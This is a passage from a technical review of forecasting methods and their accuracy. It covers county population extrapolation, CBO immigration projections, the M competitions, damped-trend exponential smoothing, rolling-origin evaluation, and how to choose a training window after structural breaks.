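Rayer's 2004 paper also included the no-change forecast. On censuses from 1930 to 2000, its median error was 9.5% at ten years and 17.2% at twenty, compared with 7.9% and 14.9% for the linear method. The no-change forecast was slightly more accurate at thirty years (24.0% against 24.9%) and at forty (29.6% against 31.9%). For the typical county, extrapolating past growth therefore improved forecasts at ten and twenty years, but not at thirty or forty. The no-change forecast is still a poor choice for anyone who cares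 about the direction of the error, because it is too low for most counties that have been growing.

### Small, shrinking and fast-growing places

National averages are a poor guide to the error for a particular county. In Rayer's 2008 results, the linear method's twenty-year forecasts were off by an average of 41.0% in counties with fewer than 2,500 people. The average error was 17.3% in counties of 15,000 to 30,000 and 15.7% in those above 100,000, so most of the improvement occurs below about 30,000 people.

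Past growth makes a larger difference, and it changes which method is best. These are average errors for twenty-year forecasts from twenty-year base periods:

| Change per decade in the base period | Linear | Exponential | Shift-share | Constant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell by more than 15% | 49.1% | 29.0% | 86.1% | 45.7% |
| Fell by 5–15% | 18.3% | 15.9% | 40.5% | 39.3% |
| Between −5% and +5% | 14.2% | 14.2% | 18.9% | 27.2% |
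| Grew by 5–15% | 17.3% | 18.2% | 17.4% | 21.0% |
| Grew by 15–30% | 20.9% | 26.6% | 23.8% | 20.6% |
| Grew by more than 30% | 30.6% | 107.8% | 38.5% | 29.3% |

On average, the linear forecasts were too low by 48.9% in the counties that had been shrinking fastest, and the exponential forecasts were too high by 98.7% in those that had been growing fastest. Rapid decline and rapid growth both tended to moderate. Forecasters can partly allow for this change of trend in advance, because it depends on how unusual the past growth was.

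Rayer tried to use the pattern by choosing a method for each county. One rule used the exponential method for counties that had shrunk by more than 5% per decade, constant share for those that had grown by more than 15%, and the linear method for the rest. It reduced the average error from 19.7% to 18.2% at twenty years and from 31.0% to 27.6% at thirty. But Rayer chose the rule after seeing which methods had worked in each group and scored it on the same forecasts, so some of the gain probably comes from fitting the rule to those forecasts. A fair test would have chosen the rule from the earlier decades and scored it on the later ones.

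### When national growth changes direction

A change that affects most places at once is much harder to allow for. Rayer found that whether forecasts were too high or too low depended far more on the launch year than on the base period. On average across counties, ten-year forecasts from 1970 were too low, those from 1980 too high and those from 1990 too low. In the 2004 paper, this pattern held for all five base periods, which ranged from ten to fifty years.

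The reason is that the typical county grew faster in the 1970s than in any other decade of the century, before slowing in the 1980s and picking up again in the 1990s. A forecaster in 1970 had no data from the coming boom, however far back the base period went. The nation as a whole grew slowly in the 1970s, but the median county boomed, and these averages count each county equally. For this kind of error, the test contains only a few independent events, even though it covers 2,482 counties.

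Official state projections had similar errors. Rayer compared the Census Bureau's five-year projections with trend extrapolations for the same states. On average, every version of both was too high for 1970 and 1990 and too low for 1980 and 2000.

The Bureau's evaluation of its national projections, *Accuracy of the U.S. Census Bureau National Population Projections*, found that such mistakes began when its forecasters failed to foresee turning points, particularly in fertility and net immigration (arrivals minus departures). Poor starting data made some projections wrong from the outset, and their errors stayed high for the rest of the forecast period.

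The evaluation also found that simple assumptions of constancy often did better than the Bureau's own assumptions. Constancy here means holding a component, such as the birth rate, at its latest level, so the population itself can still grow. This assumption does not predict turning points either, but it does better when a component's trends tend not to last, because it does not extend the old trend past a turning point. Suppose net immigration has been rising by 100,000 a year and starts to fall by 100,000 a year. Three years later, a forecast of constant immigration is 300,000 too high, and a forecast that extended the rise is 600,000 too high. If the rise had continued, the constant forecast would have been 300,000 too low and the other exactly right.

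The Bureau's forecasts from the 1990s were more accurate, most likely because births, deaths and migration had become more stable, according to the evaluation. Small errors during a stable period are weak evidence that forecasters had become better at predicting turning points.

### Immigration since 2022

Net immigration rose steeply between 2022 and 2024 and then fell even faster. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which projects the population for its work on the federal budget, revised its figures both up and down. In January 2024 it treated the rise as temporary rather than as a new trend, projecting net immigration of 3.3 million for that year and 2.6 million for 2025, and then a return to an average of about 1.1 million a year from 2027.

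The return came much sooner than that. CBO lowered its projection for 2025 to 2.0 million in January 2025 and to 0.4 million that September. The total reduction, 2.2 million people, is only about 0.6% of the population, but those people and their future children are missing from every later year of the projection.

CBO's long-range population projections also fell over the same period. CBO projected a population of 383 million for 2054 in its January 2024 outlook, 372 million for 2055 a year later, and 367 million for 2055 in September 2025. In January 2026 it projected 364 million for 2056. Lower immigration accounts for only part of the decline, because CBO also lowered the number of births it assumed.

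The estimates of past immigration were also changing. The Census Bureau first estimated net international migration in the year to mid-2023 at 1.1 million, then revised it to 2.3 million in December 2024. A forecaster using the official estimates at the end of 2023 would have missed about half of that year's immigration, and immigration was already falling by the time the Bureau published the revision.

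## The forecasting competitions: one test date, many test dates and damped trends

The M competitions, named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, covered a wider range of methods and series than the county tests, which compared a few simple methods on one kind of series. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reports the first competition. It used 1,001 series of company and industry data, economic statistics and demographic figures, of which 181 were yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly. Experts fitted 24 methods to the earlier values of each series and forecast the last 6 years, 8 quarters or 18 months. The Box-Jenkins method took more than an hour of an expert's time per series, so they applied it and two other methods to only 111 series.

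M2, published in 1993, had only 29 series, but its forecasters worked in real time and could use their own judgment. M3 (2000) returned to pure extrapolation, with 3,003 series and 24 methods. M4 (2018), described in *The M4 Competition*, had 100,000 series and 61 methods. M, M3 and M4 tested each series from a single origin. The series in the first competition ended at different dates, which spread the origins over time, but each series provided only one forecast per horizon.

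### Why simple methods held up

The best-known result of the first competition is that complex statistical methods were not reliably more accurate than simple ones. Makridakis and colleagues thought sophistication mattered less the more random the data were. This fits the trade-off between bias and variance, because a method with more parameters must estimate more from the same noisy points.

They also thought that some of the complex methods extrapolated too much trend. Simple exponential smoothing, which forecasts no growth, did relatively well against them, but it did badly on yearly data, where most series had strong trends, and it fell further behind as the horizon lengthened. The results also depended on the kind of series. One complex method, Emanuel Parzen's, had an average error of 11.2% on economy-wide series and 18.4% on company data.

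Straight lines overshoot for two likely reasons. First, growth spurts often end, as they did in the fastest-growing counties. Second, among many noisy series, the steepest fitted slopes tend to be those where the noise happened to point the same way as the trend, so the true slopes are usually flatter. The forecast then multiplies the excess slope by the horizon.

Averaging forecasts improved accuracy with little extra work. The simple average of six methods was more accurate than any of the six, and it also beat an average weighted by how well each method had fitted past data. In M4, 12 of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations. None of the six pure machine-learning entries beat the organizers' benchmark, which was itself an average of simple methods. But the winner, which combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, had an error almost 10% lower than the benchmark's, so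 a more complex method could improve accuracy when it had 100,000 series to learn from.

### Exponential smoothing as a fading window

A fixed window gives each of its points full weight and then drops them abruptly. Exponential smoothing lets the weights fade instead. In its simplest form, it keeps a running estimate of the series' current level and moves it part of the way towards each new value:

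new level = α × new value + (1 − α) × old level

With α = 0.2, the latest value has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, the next 12.8%, and so on. The average age of the data is four periods, the same as in a nine-point window, although about 11% of the weight falls on values more than nine periods old. Like a shorter window, a larger α follows changes faster but lets in more noise.

Holt's method adds a slope, which it smooths in the same way:

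new level = α × new value + (1 − α) × (old level + old slope)

new slope = γ × (new level − old level) + (1 − γ) × old slope

forecast = level + h × slope

Suppose the old level is 50, the old slope is 3, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.2. The method forecasts 53, but the new value is 57. The new level is halfway between the two, at 55. The level has risen by 5, so the new slope is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4, and the forecast for ten periods ahead is 55 + 34 = 89. If the new value had been 53, that forecast would have been 83. The higher slope accounts for two-thirds of the difference.

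Forecasters usually choose α and γ by minimizing the one-step errors within the training data. The data therefore determine how quickly older observations lose weight, but the forecast is still a straight line that continues indefinitely.

### Damping the trend

Gardner, who worked on inventories for the US Navy, was concerned about forecasts of demand for spare parts that were too high and led to excess stocks. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, added a third parameter to Holt's method, φ (phi), which makes the forecast growth shrink at each step:

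forecast = level + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × slope

With φ = 0.9, the first step adds 0.9 times the current slope, the second 0.81 times and the third 0.729 times. The sum in brackets equals φ(1 − φʰ)/(1 − φ). For ten steps, that is 9 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 5.9. As h grows, 0.9ʰ approaches zero, so the total added never exceeds 9 times the current slope.

| Multiples of the current slope added | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | Upper limit |
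|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 1 (straight line) | 1.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | none |
| φ = 0.98 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 9.0 | 16.3 | 49 |
| φ = 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 7.9 | 9 |
| φ = 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4 |

The method also multiplies the old slope by φ whenever it updates the level and slope. If φ is 0, the forecast is flat and the method is simple exponential smoothing.

The original reason for damping was practical, but Gardner and McKenzie later supplied a theory. In their *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, φ measures how persistent the trend is. Their *Why the damped trend works* (2011) describes a model in which the current slope survives each period with probability φ. When it doesn't survive, the next slope is zero on average. With φ = 0.9, the slope has a 10% chance of ending in each period and lasts for nine more periods on average, which is why the upper limit is nine times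 the slope.

Damping helps when breaks tend to bring the slope back towards zero. Unlike this model, the earlier calculation with random breaks made the slope equally likely to rise or fall by 1. Such breaks do not change the expected slope, so damping would only add bias.

From a level of 50 and a slope of 3 per period, a straight-line trend reaches 80 after ten periods, and a damped trend with φ = 0.9 reaches 67.6. If growth stops immediately, the straight-line forecast is too high by 30 and the damped forecast by 17.6. If the slope stays at 3, the straight-line forecast is correct and the damped forecast is too low by 12.4. If the slope rises to 4, the straight-line forecast is too low by 10 and the damped forecast by 22.4. Damping gives the smaller error only if growth over the ten periods averages less than about 79% of its current rate.

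### When damping helped and when it lost

Gardner and McKenzie ran Holt's method with and without damping on the 1,001 series from the first competition. They chose φ separately for each series.

| Steps ahead | Series tested | Mean error, straight | Mean error, damped | Median error, straight | Median error, damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 8.7% | 8.3% | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 1,001 | 12.8% | 12.1% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
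| 6 | 1,001 | 19.7% | 17.9% | 9.1% | 9.3% |
| 8 | 820 | 20.0% | 17.7% | 9.5% | 9.0% |
| 12 | 617 | 19.9% | 16.7% | 10.2% | 9.3% |
| 18 | 617 | 24.8% | 21.7% | 13.0% | 11.9% |

For both versions, the mean error more than doubles between step 1 and step 6. It then levels off until step 12, partly because the yearly series end after step 6 and the quarterly series after step 8. Only monthly series remain at 12 steps (one year). Because the rows do not all cover the same series, they do not form a single error curve, but methods can be compared fairly within each row.

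Damping reduces the mean error at every horizon in the table, by 0.4 percentage points at one step and 3.1 at eighteen. The median error falls less and is slightly higher at six steps, so much of the benefit comes from avoiding very large errors. Poor starting values can also cause such errors. In the original competition, Holt's method had a mean error of 48.3% at eighteen steps, almost twice the 24.8% in the table, while its median was only 13.6%. That version got its starting level and slope by working backwards through each series, which often produced negative initial forecasts.

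On the yearly series in the 111-series sample, damping made almost no difference on average. Most of these series had strong trends, and the fitting procedure damped only about 20% of them. It damped more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly series, whose trends were more erratic, and their forecasts improved.

Rudolf Lewandowski's commercial system damped the trend in every series, more strongly when the data were noisy. Its median errors were among the best in the first competition, particularly at long horizons, but its mean error was poor. On series with strong trends, its forecasts fell far below the data, and some of the errors were extremely large.

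Gardner and McKenzie designed their method after seeing the results of the first competition, so those 1,001 series were not an independent test. On the newer M3 data, the damped trend had an average error of 13.6%, measured as a percentage of the average of forecast and outcome. When Gardner and McKenzie refitted the method to the M3 series, it damped the growth in 84% of them, or 70% when the starting slope came from all the training data instead of the first five points. The share was higher for monthly series (78% to 93%) than for yearly ones (57% to 71%). The damping percentages describe the fit to past data and do not by themselves show that damping improved the forecasts.

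Theta, the most accurate method in M3, also weakened the trend. Its forecasts are equivalent to simple exponential smoothing plus a constant yearly or monthly step, equal to half the slope of a straight line fitted to the data.

### Several origins and a different winner

In 1992 Robert Fildes, a co-author of the first competition's results, objected to testing from a single origin, because the ranking of methods may reflect what happened after that date, as it did in the ten-point example. Testing more series doesn't remove this problem if the same recession affects many of them.

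Fildes, Hibon and colleagues (1998), in *Generalising about univariate forecasting methods*, repeated the comparison with several origins. They used 261 monthly series on telephone circuits in service in different parts of one American state. Each series had 71 observations, and the researchers forecast up to 18 months ahead from months 23, 31, 38, 45 and 53. About two-thirds of the series fell steadily, roughly a quarter rose and then fell, and most had outliers.

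The best method was the robust trend, which essentially adds the median monthly change to the latest value. Using the median makes the method resistant to outliers. If five monthly changes are −2, −2, −3, −2 and +40, their average is +6.2, but their median is −2.

On the 1,001 series of the first competition, however, the robust trend was less accurate than simple smoothing or the damped trend. The telephone study differed from the first competition in the number of origins and the kind of data, so either could explain the change in ranking. The steady declines in the telephone data are the more likely explanation, since a method that assumes a constant trend should do well on series that have one. J. Scott Armstrong, in Armstrong, Koehler and colleagues' *Commentaries on "Generalizing about univariate forecasting methods"*, criticized the study for not dividing the two collections into more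 types of series. Doing so would have made it easier to tell which result applies to a new series.

The telephone study also ranked Holt's straight line above the damped trend. Gardner and Diaz-Saiz (2008), in *Exponential smoothing in the telecommunications data*, used the same origins but fitted the methods differently, and the order reversed:

| Mean absolute percentage error | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | Average, months 1–18 |
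|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust trend (1998) | 1.11% | 3.95% | 7.54% | 11.80% | 6.19% |
| Holt, straight line (1998) | 1.36% | 5.28% | 9.82% | 15.05% | 8.05% |
| Damped trend (1998) | 1.35% | 5.77% | 12.29% | 19.00% | 9.72% |
| Holt, straight line (2008) | 1.26% | 4.76% | 9.00% | 13.83% | 7.37% |
| Damped trend (2008) | 1.24% | 4.35% | 8.33% | 12.98% | 6.84% |
| Smoothing with a constant step (2008) | 1.17% | 4.01% | 7.56% | 11.73% | 6.23% |

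The largest improvement came from searching more thoroughly for the parameters. On the original data, this alone reduced the damped trend's error at 18 months from 19.0% to 14.8%, although its one-month error rose from 1.35% to 1.45%. The one-month errors therefore did not show that the earlier parameters were bad for long horizons.

The second change was to the training window. If a series had turned downwards within its first 23 months, Gardner and Diaz-Saiz discarded everything before its peak. When the early rise was included, the fitted φ was low because that trend had not lasted, and the forecasts levelled off while the series kept falling. Removing the old data cut the average error from 7.82% to 7.24%, and a fitting criterion less sensitive to outliers cut it further to 6.84%.

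The trimming rule used only data available at the first origin. But the researchers designed it after looking at plots of the series, and they knew from the telephone business to expect declines. An automatic rule might not have done as well on unfamiliar data.

Smoothing with a constant step was almost as accurate overall as the robust trend. It was the most accurate method for forecasts made from months 23 and 31, while the robust trend was slightly better from the three later origins. Theta, which had done very well in M3, had an average error of at least 7.57%. It projects only half the slope of the trend, which was too little for series that kept falling at the same rate.

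Even five origins provide less evidence than five independent tests would. At most two of the five 18-month forecasts for each series cover entirely separate periods, and all 261 series came from the same state and industry.

### A machine-learning model on one split and on 47

*Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón, 2026) applies both kinds of test to forecasts of air pollution, measured as the daily concentration of small airborne particles in Elche, Spain, one to seven days ahead. Its machine-learning model is XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

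XGBoost, trained on data from 2017 to 2022 and tested on 2023, beat the no-change forecast at all seven horizons, with an RMSE 23% to 30% lower. A second test moved the origin forward month by month from 2020 to 2023, retraining the model each time on all earlier data, which gave 47 test periods. At one day ahead, XGBoost's average error was 19% higher than the no-change forecast's, and it failed to beat that forecast in 34 of the 47 periods. Its average error was about equal at two to four days and 7% to 14% lower at five to seven days.

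SARIMA, a standard statistical model with a weekly pattern, beat the no-change forecast at every horizon in the monthly test, by 3% at one day and about 20% at six days. It was also more accurate than XGBoost throughout.

The single split tested only 2023 and gave XGBoost six years of training data, whereas the earliest monthly forecasts had three, with many days missing. Some of the lost advantage may therefore come from harder years or smaller training sets rather than from the larger number of origins. The paper's title refers to reversed rankings, but García Crespi and colleagues give a single-split score only for XGBoost. Their results show that it lost its lead over the no-change forecast at short horizons, but not that it had ever been ahead of SARIMA. The data come from one monitoring station, and the researchers did not test the differences for statistical significance.

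### How often to refit

In the 1998 telephone study, choosing the smoothing parameters again at every origin was more accurate than choosing them once at the first origin. Choosing them once was still more accurate than using standard values from the literature.

Refitting costs more for large retailers, which often train one "global" model on thousands of products together. *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) tested ten such models on 28,298 daily Walmart sales series from the M5 competition and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers. The tests used an expanding window and a one-year test period. The retraining schedules ranged from weekly to never.

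For most of the models, never retraining increased point forecast error by less than 5%. On the weekly data, less frequent retraining even improved accuracy. Forecasts of the range of possible sales worsened more, by up to about 6% on the Walmart data. Retraining once a month instead of once a week often cut computing time by about 75%.

Zanotti attributes the small losses to stable demand, which showed no marked trends or drift in either collection. A model trained before a trend break could lose much more. A second study, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025), added daily series from M4 and compared the global models with exponential smoothing fitted to each series separately. The smoothing forecasts became steadily less accurate as the time between refits grew. This result is more relevant to a forecaster who extends the trend of a single series.

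## Economic series with past breaks: methods for choosing the window

With exponential smoothing, fitting the model determines how quickly old data lose weight, but economists more often choose a training window. Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, ask whether someone forecasting inflation should use the last ten years of data or the last thirty. Thirty years give steadier estimates, but inflation may no longer behave as it did at the start of that period. In 1996 the economists James Stock and Mark Watson examined forecasting models for many American series and found signs of unstable parameters in a substantial proportion, as Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013) note in *Robust Forecast Methods and Monitoring during Structural Change*.

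Economists rarely fit a straight line to the date. They usually turn the series into growth rates first and then predict the next value from recent ones or from other variables. The simplest version is a first-order autoregression:

next value = a + b × latest value + noise

The coefficient b measures persistence. If b is 0.9, nine-tenths of any deviation from the average is expected to remain one period later. A trend break in the original series becomes a lasting shift in its average growth rate, which usually appears as a change in the value of a. Persistence and the strength of the link to another variable can also change.

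### Finding the break date

In the oldest standard test, published by Gregory Chow in 1960, the forecaster must name a possible break date in advance, fit the model separately before and after that date, and check whether the fit improves by more than chance would explain. If the date is unknown, the forecaster can repeat the test for many dates and take the largest result, as Donald Andrews proposed in 1993. The largest of many results is often high by chance, so this version has a stricter threshold. In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks.

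All these tests need data on both sides of the break, so they typically exclude break dates in the last 5% to 15% of the sample. With forty years of quarterly data, 15% is six years. A forecaster therefore cannot use these tests to find a very recent break.

### Five ways to choose a window

Pesaran and Timmermann showed that data from before a break often help forecasts made after it, but a forecaster still has to decide how much of the data to keep. They then compared five methods for deciding this. The simplest estimates the break date and discards all earlier data.

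The trade-off method estimates the break date, the coefficients on each side and the amount of noise on each side. It then calculates which share of old data would minimize the expected squared error. Take a series that varies around a constant average, which shifts once by d, while the standard deviation of the noise stays at σ. With n observations since the break, the formula reduces to:

best share of old data in the window = σ² / (2 × n × d²)

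With ten observations since the break, the best share of old observations in the window is 20% (two or three observations) if the shift is half of σ, and 80% (forty observations) if it is a quarter of σ. But the average of ten observations has a standard error of 0.32σ, so the forecaster cannot reliably tell these two cases apart.

The third method, cross-validation, is a form of rolling-origin evaluation. It keeps the data in time order and does not use the size of the break. With 100 observations, the forecaster might reserve the last 25. For each possible start date, the forecaster fits the model from that date up to the origin, forecasts the next observation, then moves the origin forward by one and repeats until all 25 have been forecast. The forecaster then picks the start date with the smallest mean square error and refits the model on all data from that date to the present.

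The fourth method uses the same test but keeps every start date. It averages the forecasts with weights inversely proportional to their mean square errors, so a window with twice the mean square error gets half the weight. The fifth does not use the test and gives all windows equal weight. This still favours recent data, because the latest observations are in every window and the oldest are in only one.

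| Method | Needs the break date? | Needs the break size? | Reserves data for a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-break data only | Yes | No | No |
| Trade-off window | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cross-validation | Optional | No | Yes |
| Weighted average | Optional | No | Yes |
| Equal average | Optional | No | No |

Given an estimate of the break date, the last three methods can rule out start dates after the break, since those would leave out good data.

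Pesaran and Timmermann tested the methods on 5,000 simulated samples for each kind of break. The variable they forecast depended on its own previous value and on a second variable. In the table, the small break raises the second variable's coefficient from 1 to 1.5, and the large break raises it from 1 to 2. Each figure is a method's mean square error one step ahead, divided by the mean square error from using all 100 observations. Only the first two of the five methods use an estimated break date.

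| Break, and observation after which it comes | Post-break | Trade-off | Cross-validation | Weighted average | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Small, 50 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Small, 75 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Large, 50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Large, 75 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Noise quadruples, 75 | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

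Using only post-break data works well when the break is large, because large breaks are easy to date. The equal average is at least as good as any other method in the table for small breaks, which are hard to date. For the small break after observation 75, the post-break method would have scored 0.75 instead of 0.86 with the true date. When only the noise increases, discarding the old data is a mistake, because the coefficients have not changed and the old observations are less noisy.

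Cross-validation does much worse when the large break comes late. It reserves 25 observations and needs at least ten more to fit the model, so its windows can start no later than observation 65 and always include some data from before the break. Supplying the true break date did not change its score.

The trade-off method was slightly less accurate than the post-break method whenever a coefficient changed, even when both used the true break date. The forecaster still has to estimate the break size, and errors in that estimate outweighed the gain from choosing the window more carefully. The potential gain was probably small because every simulated sample had at least 25 observations after the break. Pesaran and Timmermann favoured a general procedure of estimating the break date and then using cross-validation to choose among windows that start no later than the break.

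If a series has two breaks, with persistence falling and later returning to its old value, the oldest data become useful again and the data in the middle are misleading. No single window that runs up to the present can include the oldest data without the middle. In simulations of two breaks in persistence with 100 observations, the best method was either cross-validation or the equal average, each applied without a break date.

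In an autoregression, old data can reduce bias, which cannot happen with a straight-line trend that breaks once. Short samples tend to give estimates of the coefficient b that are too low. Hännikäinen explains in *Selection of an estimation window in the presence of data revisions* (2016) that if b was higher before the break, including old data raises the estimate, and the two errors partly cancel. Nocciola found in *Finite sample forecast properties and window length under breaks in cointegrated systems* (2019) that old data can also help in models of several series that move together in the long run. In one simulation with ten observations after the break, adding five old observations made the forecasts worse than adding none, but adding twenty or more made them better.

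### When the relationship drifts

A relationship can also change a little every quarter, with no break date to find. Inoue and colleagues designed their method for this case. The method first tests whether the coefficients are constant, and if the test detects no change, the forecaster uses all the data.

The forecaster can first make a pilot forecast from a regression whose coefficients each change linearly over time. This regression follows drift better than an ordinary one, but it is noisier because it has twice as many parameters. The forecaster then fits the ordinary regression to windows of many lengths and chooses the one whose forecast is closest to the pilot forecast. With 200 observations, the narrowest range of window lengths that Inoue and colleagues tried was about 51 to 137 observations.

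They also showed that the best window length is proportional to the number of observations raised to the power of two-thirds. If eight times as many observations cover the same drift, the best window is four times as long. This rule does not give the length itself, because the constant of proportionality is unknown.

A forecaster could also use the pilot forecast directly. In the simulations, forecasts from similar regressions worked well one step ahead and sometimes beat those from the chosen window, but they tended to do poorly two steps ahead. The method also handled sudden breaks about as well as methods designed for them.

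Inoue and colleagues then forecast American output growth and inflation from 1984 to 2014 and compared their method with a fixed ten-year window. For output growth one quarter ahead, their method often had the smaller RMSE, by 1.3% to 7.7%. For inflation, it rarely beat the ten-year window at short horizons, although it helped some models at longer ones. In their tests, the coefficients appeared unstable in the output models but stable in the inflation models. The method uses the full record when the coefficients test as stable, so short-term inflation forecasts apparently gained little from data more than ten years old. The method also did worse during the recession of 2007–2009, when one extreme quarter dominated the errors.

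### Fixed windows, averages and monitoring

Researchers disagree about fixed windows. In 2009, Todd Clark and Michael McCracken compared many small models of the American economy. Averages across models and shrinkage, which pulls estimated coefficients towards preset values, were consistently among the best methods. Fixed windows and exponentially declining weights were consistently among the worst. In another paper that year, they combined forecasts from an expanding window with forecasts from a fixed one.

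The worked example with the straight line shows why such a combination can help. At σ = 2, five points after the slope change, averaging the ten-step forecasts from the five-point and twenty-point windows gives an RMSE of 7.0, compared with 7.9 for the five-point window alone and 11.0 for the twenty-point window alone. The average has half the bias of the twenty-point window and much less noise than the five-point window. The best single window is more accurate than the average, but choosing it requires knowing about the break.

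In 2006, Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White argued that a fixed window often gives more reliable forecasts than an expanding one when the model is wrong, for example because it leaves out a gradual change. They also proposed a test of forecast accuracy that requires a window of constant length.

Part of the disagreement comes from the purpose of the test. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, distinguish between testing whether a model would forecast better if its coefficients were known exactly, as they would be with unlimited data, and testing whether it forecasts better with coefficients estimated from the available sample. A larger model can forecast better with known coefficients but worse with estimated ones, because it has more of them to estimate. Giacomini and White's test addresses the second question, and a window of constant length suits it because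 each forecast uses the same amount of data.

A direct comparison on many series is more useful to someone who only wants accurate forecasts. Eklund and colleagues made one and also tested whether forecasters should watch for breaks as new data arrive.

Monitoring a series for breaks requires a special test because repeating an ordinary one makes a false alarm more likely. A forecaster who ran one 5% test each quarter for ten years, with independent results, would have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. The monitoring method uses a running total of the one-step forecast errors, scaled by their usual size. While the model holds, positive and negative errors tend to cancel. After a break they often accumulate in one direction, and the method signals a break when the total crosses a boundary. The boundary widens over time to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at the chosen level.

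After an alarm, the forecaster treats the alarm date as the break date and waits for a few observations. The forecaster then combines two models, one fitted to all the data and the other only to data since the alarm. The second model's weight rises steadily until the forecast uses only that model.

In simulations with a single break in persistence, monitoring reacted slowly. When the persistence parameter b jumped from −0.6 to 0.8, monitoring reduced the RMSE by at most 8% compared with using all the data. An equally weighted average over all windows reduced it by 33%, and a fixed window of 20 observations by 52%. When nothing changed, monitoring did not increase the error, while the average increased it by 1% and the short fixed window by 9%.

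Eklund and colleagues then applied the methods to 94 British and 97 American quarterly series, forecasting one quarter ahead with a first-order autoregression. The table shows each method's RMSE relative to the expanding window's, averaged over the series. With slow decay, each observation's weight is 5% lower than the next one's. The fast-decay method averages three forecasts, with decay rates of 10%, 20% and 30%.

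| Period | Monitoring | Fixed, 40 quarters | Fixed, 60 quarters | Equal average | Slow decay | Fast decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1992–1999 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.05 |
| UK, 2000–2008 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| US, 1975–1986 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| US, 1986–1997 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| US, 1998–2008 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.31 |

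The equal average had a lower mean error than the 60-quarter fixed window in four of the five periods, and it needs no choice of window length. Forecasters of day-ahead electricity prices use similar averages. But the equal average's advantage over the expanding window depends on how common breaks are. A test on the full record found breaks in 33 of the British series but only six of the American ones, and in 1975–1986 none of the methods beat the expanding window on average.

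The methods also differed greatly in risk, which the mean errors don't show. For one American series in 1998–2008, fast decay had an error almost sixteen times that of the expanding window. The equal average's error in that period was at most 11% above the expanding window's. Monitoring avoided large losses in most periods but improved the mean error by no more than 3%, so Eklund and colleagues found it hard to recommend.

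These tests used revised data. Hännikäinen instead used the figures available at each origin and looked only at the period immediately after a break, where the expanding window often did best. For American inflation from spring 1982 to autumn 1984, after a sharp fall, the alternatives, which included fixed windows, exponential weights and the equal average, had errors 7.5% to 52.9% larger than the expanding window's. The longest window was also the most accurate at first in the worked example.

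The inflation result comes from ten forecasts after a single break, and Hännikäinen identified that break from a chart of the whole series. The result also depends on the model. When Hännikäinen forecast the change in inflation instead of its level, the alternatives came much closer to the expanding window in accuracy, and several were more accurate than it when judged against revised figures. For output growth after the 2008 financial crisis, the equal average and the expanding window were within 1% of each other in accuracy when the model used the latest available figures.

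The latest release of a series mixes old figures that the statistical office has revised many times with recent ones that it has hardly revised. Fitting the expanding-window model only to first releases avoided this mixture and reduced its errors by 4% to 14%.

### Trying many windows and reporting the best

Exchange-rate researchers have used windows ranging from 93 months in one well-known paper to 216 in another. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, warn that the freedom to choose a window makes it easy to find impressive results by chance. A researcher who tries many windows and reports only the best one is data snooping, even if every forecast in the test used only earlier data.

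They measured the problem with simulated samples of 200 observations that contained no real effect. A 5% test should give a false positive one time in twenty. When the researcher tried five windows and kept the most favourable result, the rate rose to more than 13%. When the researcher tried every window length from 30 to 170, it reached 18% to 25%, depending on the test. The problem persisted in much larger samples.

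Trying only one window avoids this error but can cause the opposite one, because a badly chosen window may miss a variable that helped to predict exchange rates for only part of the period.

Rossi and Inoue correct for the choice of window by calculating the test statistic for every window from 15% to 85% of the sample, then using either the largest value or the average. The thresholds allow for searching across windows, much as in Andrews's test for a break at an unknown date. For a standard two-sided comparison of two separate models at the 5% level, the largest value must exceed 2.75 instead of the usual 1.96.

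Cross-validation also tries many windows and picks the one that scores best on the reserved data, so that score is too favourable. The tester can avoid this problem by scoring the chosen window on later data. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, the reported errors came from the next observation, which was not used to choose the window.

Rossi and Inoue applied their correction to monthly exchange rates from 1973 to 2008. Since the early 1980s, economists had found it very hard to beat the no-change forecast over short horizons. Rossi and Inoue tested two models against it. The first used the difference between two countries' interest rates. The second used differences in inflation and in how far output was from its long-run trend, on the assumption that central banks set interest rates in response to both. With a single window of 120 months, the first model was significantly better than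 the no-change forecast for Canada and Italy, and the second for Canada and Britain.

The corrected tests gave stronger evidence for the models, despite a stricter threshold. The models tended to do best with shorter windows, which the 120-month tests had missed. Rossi and Inoue suggest that the relationships were unstable, which would favour recent data.

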